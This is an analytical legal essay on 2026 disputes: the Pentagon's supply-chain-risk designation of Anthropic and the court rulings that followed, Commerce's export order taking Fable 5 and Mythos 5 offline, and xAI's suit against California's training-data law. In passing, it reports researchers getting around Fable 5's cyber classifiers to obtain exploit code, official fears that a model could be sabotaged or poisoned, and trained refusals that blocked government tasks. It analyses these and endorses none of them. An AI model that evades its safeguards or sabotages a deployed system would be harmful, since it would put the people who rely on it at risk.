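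Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats Claude as a danger to the military and the second treats it as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

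The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which would have covered a defence contractor that used Claude only for payroll.

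The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning Michael e-mailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic products.

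### Why two statutes meant two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes. The older one, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, dates from the defence authorization act for fiscal 2011. It lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of national security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" them. Anthropic sought ordinary judicial review of the section 3252 designation in the federal court in San Francisco, and challenged the two social media posts in the same suit.

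The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, rather than an adversary who may subvert a system. When Anthropic filed, Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. The Act bars every other court from reviewing the exclusion.

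Anthropic filed in both courts on 9 March. Neither court could cancel the designation under the statute the other was reviewing, so the company had to win in both to remove it entirely.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Under review | The two posts and the designation under the older statute | The designation under the 2018 Act |
| First ruling | 26 March: preliminary injunction | 8 April: no suspension, but a fast hearing |
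| Final ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins on almost every claim | 25 September: Anthropic loses, two to one |
| Free speech | Officials retaliated for public criticism | Officials acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Prior hearing | Necessary, since officials showed no urgency | Unnecessary, since notice and a chance to reply came promptly |
| Evidence | No articulable basis for fearing sabotage | "Ample support" for the risk |
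| Remedy | Cancellation and a permanent injunction | None |

### The judgment in California

Judge Rita Lin's injunction of 26 March restored the situation that existed before the posts, but left the Pentagon free to change AI suppliers in the ordinary way. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay, and the parties agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Lin's final judgment in August rested on three main grounds.

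The first was retaliation for speech. Plaintiffs often struggle to prove the motive behind an official act, but here officials had put theirs in writing. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" in his post. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. Its lawyers answered that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract clause was reason enough. But in another filing they had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract's terms. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have protected the company.

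The government's lawyers also asked for the more lenient test that applies when the government acts as an employer or a buyer. Lin declined because a buyer ends its own contract but does not forbid its other suppliers from dealing with the company. She added that the government would have lost under that test too.

The second ground was due process. When the government damages a company's reputation, the company is entitled to a hearing only if it also loses a legal right. Lin held that losing the right to compete for federal work met this test. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon had shown no emergency that justified delaying the hearing, and it could not claim secrecy because it had filed its entire record publicly.

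A hearing would also have exposed the mistake in Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that the company has no access to a model once the military has installed it, that an installed model does not change, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before use. Michael repeated his warning in a declaration of 17 March but left it out of his next one a week later. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing only that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

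Lin's third ground was that the designation violated the statute and was arbitrary and capricious. She interpreted the older statute as targeting covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth also had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he only asserted that none were available. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who led the contract talks, wrote it instead. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext because officials prepared them one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

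Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had acted ultra vires by ordering every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that Anthropic's passing mention of the procurement statutes did not show a breach of the separation of powers.

### Two defeats in Washington

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation during the case (*D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. They accepted that Anthropic's losses would be irreparable because it could not recover the money, and scheduled a hearing for May. Contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported, even though Lin had blocked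 the wider measures two weeks earlier.

The judges' remarks at the May hearing suggested how they would vote. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government".

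Katsas, writing for himself and Rao in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), began by interpreting the 2018 Act. It covers anyone who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and similar actors in mind, so the Act required bad intent. Katsas disagreed, concluding that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) recounts, he reached this reading by taking "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it.

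On that reading, the evidence did not need to show hostility. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and Katsas noted that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation abroad. In his view, the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would do what it needed.

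Katsas then dealt with the constitutional claims. The 2018 Act normally requires notice before an exclusion but lets an agency head delay it for an urgent national security interest. The majority found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI.

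Henderson's dissent concerned only the meaning of the 2018 Act. Using the same methods of interpretation and the Act's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was worried about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor that can and will enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses not just a risk but a certainty.

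The majority's one good textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "an adversary" in the older statute. But that change concerns who might do the harm, while Henderson's objection is about the kind of harm. A reader who sees "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" and "extract data" would not expect the next item to be a licence condition that the customer has read. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary over Congress's account of the threat.

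The definition matters beyond Anthropic because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. If a refusal counts as denying use, the only limits left in the 2018 Act are that an exclusion must be necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Pentagon decides whether both conditions are met, and courts review its judgement leniently. A developer could also come under government pressure both for refusing requests and for having weak safeguards. Three months after the designation, the Commerce Department took two newer Anthropic models offline following a dispute over a weakness in one model's safeguards.

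### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody suspects them of hostility, that he skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's judgment. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supported the request, as did former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

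By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it would. He relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three is a small sample, and the court rarely rehears cases, but a split panel and a contrary judgment on the same facts are the kind of circumstances in which it does.

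### Deference, evidence and remedy

The two courts agreed that judges owe the government deference on national security, but they applied it to different questions. Katsas thought national security assessments called for "more deference". He left it to Hegseth to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the case summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin was willing to defer to a security prediction only if there was some concrete reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its product, and she found none. She also held that the government's view of its own constitutional limits gets no deference.

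Much of the disagreement is about how judges should treat an AI model that nobody fully understands. Rao and Katsas thought the model's opacity supported the Pentagon, since officials could not be sure how Claude would behave. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Opacity therefore could not explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and kept buying from its competitors. The British Treasury lost its case against Bank Mellat over a similar objection, that it had singled out one Iranian bank among several.

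Lin's argument is the stronger one if the worry is sabotage, because the Pentagon tests Claude on its own scenarios before using it, and nothing in the record suggested that the tests would miss a hidden defect. Her answer is less complete if the worry is that a model trained to follow certain values will refuse a task in a situation that nobody tested. That could happen without any bad faith, and Katsas emphasized that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles. But competitors also train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic differed in refusing the contract clause, and it had no technical means of enforcing its terms about autonomous weapons and surveillance on Claude Gov.

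The courts also read the same incidents differently. The government's main example of a refused task involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, which rejected some of its prompts, and that Anthropic had worked with officials to fix the problem. The dispute over the foreign operation began when an Anthropic executive reportedly raised questions with a software supplier about Claude's role in it. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Lin concluded that these incidents gave no reason to fear sabotage. Katsas read the 2018 Act as requiring them to show only that Anthropic's restrictions could interfere.

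The statutes' different wording therefore explains part of the split. A supplier can fall within "any person may manipulate" without being an adversary who may subvert a system, so the two readings are compatible. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin was directly reviewing the angry posts of 27 February, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the formal determination. But both designations relied on Michael's memo, which complained about the press.

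Lin cancelled the designation under the older statute and Hegseth's order to contractors. She added a permanent injunction because cancelling those two measures would not have stopped agencies from carrying out the President's post. The government had asked her to leave the designation in force while the Pentagon came up with better reasons for it. The D.C. Circuit had done this in Hesai's case, so Hesai won its argument about notice but stayed on the list. Lin refused because the Pentagon had violated the statute's substantive requirements as well as its procedural ones. She also noted that the government could not point to any harm to security in the five months the earlier injunction had been in place. If Anthropic had won in Washington on notice alone, it might well have remained designated.

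Together, the rulings let other federal agencies use Claude and let defence contractors use it for private work, while the Pentagon can keep it out of its own systems and contracts.

### The government's case

The government's lawyers told the D.C. Circuit in May that the military could not rely on a company that might cut off its service because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he agreed with Lin that the government cannot end a court's review by invoking "national security". But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control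 over lawful military uses. In his view, a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but the Pentagon must be able to make demands of a supplier it depends on.

This is a good argument for buying from another supplier, but a weaker one for a formal designation, whose main additional effect is on other companies' use of Claude in defence work. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon can switch suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. The government's lawyers told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not remove Anthropic as a subcontractor. She replied that Michael had not raised this concern in his memo, and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with suspended companies. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a contractor's use of Claude could pose the same risk as the Pentagon's own.

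The government's conduct also undercut its claims of danger. After calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth wanted Claude to stay in service for up to six months. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. These actions make it harder to claim that the danger was too urgent for a hearing, although officials can want a product and still distrust its maker.

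### Losses without a claim for money

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These figures come from Anthropic, though the government did not offer competing ones.

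Government lawyers answered that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. Her reasoning is fair for the wider measures, but Anthropic grew even though the designation under the 2018 Act was in force throughout. The D.C. Circuit may therefore have been right in April to call the harm from that designation "relatively contained".

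Neither suit could have produced compensation. The D.C. Circuit can only cancel or uphold an exclusion under the 2018 Act, and the Administrative Procedure Act excludes money damages. A takings claim would probably fail, because Lin based Anthropic's right to a hearing on its reputation and its eligibility for federal work, and neither counts as property in a takings claim. She left open whether the company also had a property interest in its existing contracts. Anthropic also could not recover for damage to its reputation, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes libel.

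The government's lawyers suggested that Anthropic could sue for breach of contract, which might recover something on its direct agreements with the Pentagon. But federal contracts usually let the government withdraw for its own convenience, paying for work already done but not for the supplier's expected profit. Most of the feared losses also involved private contractors, which had no obligation to keep buying Claude. If Hegseth had carried out his other threat and compelled Anthropic to supply the military, the government would normally have had to pay for what it used.

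A court order may not bring cautious customers back. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation does not require that, but a contractor that drops Claude everywhere never has to prove which of its projects used it.

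## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

While Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's designation in two courts, a Commerce Department order took the company's two newest models offline. It was the first American emergency restriction on a leading AI model already on the market. The order lasted 18 days and ended through negotiation before any judge ruled on it.

The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, run on the same underlying system but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and repair security holes. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to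 Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order that sets up voluntary cooperation on testing new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
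| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

### What Amazon found

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, described a much graver danger. Rozenshtein reports him as saying that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic cared more about keeping its product on sale than about safety.

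Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks, and all of them could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government has published no evidence against the results. If they are right, the order removed a capability that anyone could still get from a competitor. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking officials to lift the restrictions.

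Officials had some reason to worry. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using that ability. Someone who learns of one hole in the safeguards cannot know at once whether there are bigger ones. That is a good argument for a short pause for all users, but the order was about foreigners, and an American criminal could have used the same technique.

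### An export licence for access to a model

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A public rule often follows. Lutnick required a licence for any export of the two models and for any transfer to a foreign national, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Legion's complaint, which TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* summarises.

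*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other is a military intelligence regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

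The regulation fits the order badly. It covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians and the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, who were evaluating the models when they lost access. The government could argue that only a broad ban is safe because nobody can tell over the internet who works for Chinese military intelligence. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality either, so it had to cut off Americans too.

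Commerce's past advice also adds to the doubt about whether using a model over the internet is an export. It issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

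The government's best answer is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with a lot of work, yet Commerce's rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a model's answers are controlled technology if they contain information necessary to build something like a hacking tool. That theory might justify controlling some answers, but Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole.

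Four House members from both parties raised a procedural objection. In Members of Congress' *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, they asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that the Act requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

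### Why a court could review so little

Most of these objections would ordinarily be strong arguments that the order was arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act. But the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual sections on rulemaking and court review. That leaves mainly claims that the order exceeded the government's legal authority (ultra vires) or violated the Constitution.

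The government once argued that even ultra vires claims, which allege that officials exceeded their legal powers, were barred. FedEx had sued the Commerce Department in 2019 because the rules could punish it for carrying controlled goods in any of its 15 million daily packages, whether or not it knew about them. Commerce replied that the exemption also removed the government's consent to be sued. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument because courts reviewed such claims long before the Administrative Procedure Act existed, and sovereign immunity does not protect officials who exceed their powers.

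FedEx still lost its ultra vires claim, because Commerce's reading of the statute was not plainly wrong. Bates also dismissed FedEx's claim that the rules were so irrational that they violated due process, since economic rules need only a rational link to a legitimate aim. The D.C. Circuit agreed with him about the ultra vires claim in *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022).

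Eleven days after that appeal ruling, the same court, the D.C. Circuit, showed how demanding the test is in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put a Chinese spinning mill on its export blacklist for using forced labour, which the mill denied. The mill argued that the Act's section on the blacklist refers to dangers such as weapons and terrorism and does not mention human rights. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic, held that a challenger must show that the agency broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute, not just that it misread the statute. Judges also give the agency extra deference on foreign affairs. Katsas found no such prohibition, and the Act also lets Commerce take any other necessary action that the law does not forbid.

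Katsas also doubted that an agency acts ultra vires when it breaks its own regulations. That view would hurt a challenge to the June order more than anything else in the two rulings, because much of the case against the order relies on Commerce's own rules and opinions. The list of countries, the treatment of object code and the advice on cloud software would all carry little weight.

The procedural objection looks more promising, since Congress put that requirement in the Act itself. But the Act also lets Commerce impose interim controls by informing a person that a licence is required, and the government would probably have won by arguing that this power exists for cases that cannot wait.

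Anthropic might have done better with a due process claim, because it received almost no explanation and had no chance to respond before the order took effect. But in an emergency, a hearing held afterwards is enough to satisfy due process. Anthropic's engineers met officials nearly every day from 12 June, and a judge might well have accepted those meetings as that hearing.

### Legion's suit

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so Lutnick's order applied to them directly. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could never regain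 the ground it lost to competitors. It said it would seek a preliminary injunction as well as cancellation of the order.

Legion probably had standing, although the government could have objected that Anthropic, not Commerce, switched the model off. Legion's lawyers anticipated this by writing that Anthropic "took no independent action" and only obeyed a command. This argument is convincing for the Canadian developers but less so for the American staff, whom the order did not mention. Cancelling the order would not have forced Anthropic to restore the service, but the company had publicly said it wanted to. A writer in Lawfare has similarly argued that customers can challenge the fees attached to export licences for AI chips.

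The claims themselves were weaker. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) lists three statutes that Legion accused the government of exceeding:

- The Administrative Procedure Act, under which the exemption for export controls stood in the way.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects the exchange of information. That protection stopped the first TikTok ban, but Lutnick had relied on the export control law, which has no equivalent.
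- The Export Control Reform Act. Legion argued that no category on the control list covers access to a cloud model, but an is-informed letter can apply to items that have no such category, as long as they fall under the export regulations at all.

Legion therefore had to meet the ultra vires test that the spinning mill failed, by proving that access to a model falls entirely outside the export regulations.

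Access returned on 1 July, eight days after Legion sued, and Legion withdrew the case. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case "was never just about Legion" and that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Even a very fast court would not have ruled before Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. In the dispute with the Pentagon, Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction 17 days after it sued, which is quick for a case of that size. At that speed, Legion would have had a ruling on 10 July, and Anthropic would have had one on 30 June if it had sued the morning after the order.

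Legion could have tried to continue its lawsuit. The judge in the Tornado Cash case had refused to treat that dispute as moot because the Treasury could list the service again. Lutnick had reserved a similar option when he partly relaxed the controls on 26 June, writing that he could "reevaluate and adjust" them if circumstances changed. But Legion would have been paying lawyers to challenge an order that no longer affected it, with poor odds of winning. Few customers would do that, so a government that can lift an order within weeks will seldom have to defend it in court.

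### What a claim for money would have needed

Lifting the order did not remove any duty the government had to compensate Anthropic for the 18 days. Since the ruling on the pandemic eviction ban, Anthropic would not have to concede that the order was lawful to bring a takings claim, but the claim would still face at least three difficulties.

The order was formally a licence requirement. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that having to apply for a permit is not a taking, because the permit may be granted. For a takings claim, Anthropic would need to show that Commerce had refused a licence, or that applying for one was pointless. The builders of the Barnwell reprocessing plant lost partly because their regulator had never made a final decision.

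The lost sales also divide into two groups, and the government has a defence for each. Anthropic's sales abroad fall under the old rule that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The order never forbade sales to Americans, so the government could say the company chose to stop them. The D.C. Circuit used a similar argument against ByteDance when it held that Washington was not responsible for China's export rules. Anthropic has a good reply, which is that it had 90 minutes to comply and no way to check customers' nationality. A judge who accepted this would treat the order as a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic would still have to win under the three Penn Central factors.

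The economic loss was small by the standards of takings law. If Fable 5 had six months as a leading product, the order took away about a tenth of that time, far less than the losses landowners have had to bear without compensation. Anthropic's expectations would count in its favour, because nobody had used export controls against a model before and officials had reportedly approved the release. The nature of the order would not help Anthropic much, because the government acquired nothing and acted for security, though it did single out one company.

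Legion's claim would have been worse, because it had lost only the benefit of a contract, like the buyer of steel plate in 1923.

### Why Anthropic negotiated

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding on the first day and began talks at once. It had strong commercial reasons not to fight. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Open conflict with Washington, or the risk that officials might switch its models off again, could have spoiled the sale. The company also relied on federal contracts.

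The government also wanted the ban to end quickly. Rozenshtein noted that a long one could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions. Officials were complaining about a specific flaw that engineers could fix, so a deal was easier to reach than in the Pentagon dispute, where the two sides disagreed on principle.

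The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations, more than 100 according to Bove, to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he could change the list "at any time". He also let Anthropic's foreign employees work with the model, which the order had kept from some of the company's researchers for two weeks. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

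Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, at the price of refusing more harmless coding requests. When the controls ended, it also published four commitments:

- It will give the government early access to powerful models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards.
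- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all leading developers.

Nobody outside the talks knows whether these commitments were conditions for lifting the order. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear which changes had satisfied Commerce. Some of the commitments continue testing Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. Even so, Commerce came out of the dispute with a public promise of early access that no statute required, and because nobody forced Anthropic to make the promise, a court has nothing to cancel.

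### Requests instead of orders

In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It showed officials what the models could do, and on 26 June it announced that only a small group of approved partners would have access at first. It called this a short-term step and said such reviews were not sustainable. As far as is known, Commerce did not send an is-informed letter. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products for two weeks after refusing a request, so it could guess what might happen if it refused.

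When the government only asks a company to delay a release, a court has no final agency action to cancel. A company that agrees has given up its own sales, so it has no takings claim. Customers could sue only if they proved that officials had coerced the company. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce a business into suppressing other people's speech. But in the same year it rejected claims by social media users who blamed the government for the removal of their posts, because they could not show that the platforms had acted under official pressure. GPT-5.6's customers would have had the same difficulty, especially since OpenAI described the delay as the best way to a wider release.

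The executive order of 2 June turned such requests into a system. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly said that it did not require licensing. In October 2026 Conner argued in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in Lawfare, that this is a licensing system in practice. That seems right as long as Commerce can respond to a refusal with another letter. A licensing statute would at least have published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, whereas The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

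Some members of Congress want to give the government explicit authority to shut down AI models. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down models after a catastrophic incident. Such a law would remove most of the doubt about legal authority that surrounded the June order. It might not have covered that order, though, because no catastrophe had happened.

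In early December 2026 The New York Times reported the latest request. It said the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

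A binding ban on publishing such research would be a prior restraint, and the government would have to defend it against the arguments that Daniel Bernstein used against the encryption controls of the 1990s. A request avoids that test but leaves the companies free to decline, and they seem to have accepted only part of what the agency wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up more in June, when the government could keep their products off the market and they lost customers with each day of delay. A pause in research hurts a company much less in the short run, but the agency also had less leverage, because they could keep selling their models whatever they answered.

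## Suits against state AI laws and the protection of trade secrets

Most American laws written specifically for AI come from the states. Developers have challenged several of them in court, usually on free-speech grounds. In *xAI v. Bonta*, a challenge to a California transparency law, xAI also brought a takings claim, arguing that a state that makes a company publish its trade secrets has taken its property.

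### xAI v. Bonta

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 2013 on 28 September 2024. It requires the developer of any generative AI system offered to Californians, meaning one that produces text, images or similar content, to post a "high-level summary" of the system's training data on its website. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics that the summary must cover. These include who owns the datasets or where they came from, roughly how many data points they hold, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them.

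The duty took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence are exempt. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that there is no exemption for trade secrets. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law, which allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

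xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that, by its own account, gave away no secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries too but did not sue, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes. xAI made three claims:

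- *Taking of trade secrets.* Its choice of datasets is valuable only while rivals do not know it, so publication would destroy the company's property without payment.
- *Compelled speech.* The First Amendment limits the state's power to make a company speak, as well as its power to silence one.
- *Vagueness.* AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of topics is open-ended, so a developer cannot tell how much detail is enough.

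On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) sets out his reasons. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had mostly described the industry and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. A plaintiff can usually give a judge such details under seal, so xAI could still add them. Bernal was also unpersuaded by the vagueness claim, since xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

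The speech claim came closest to succeeding. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a law that makes a company address the public directly normally has to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, unless the speech is commercial. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court had in the TikTok case. He had little evidence on whether the law demanded more than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success.

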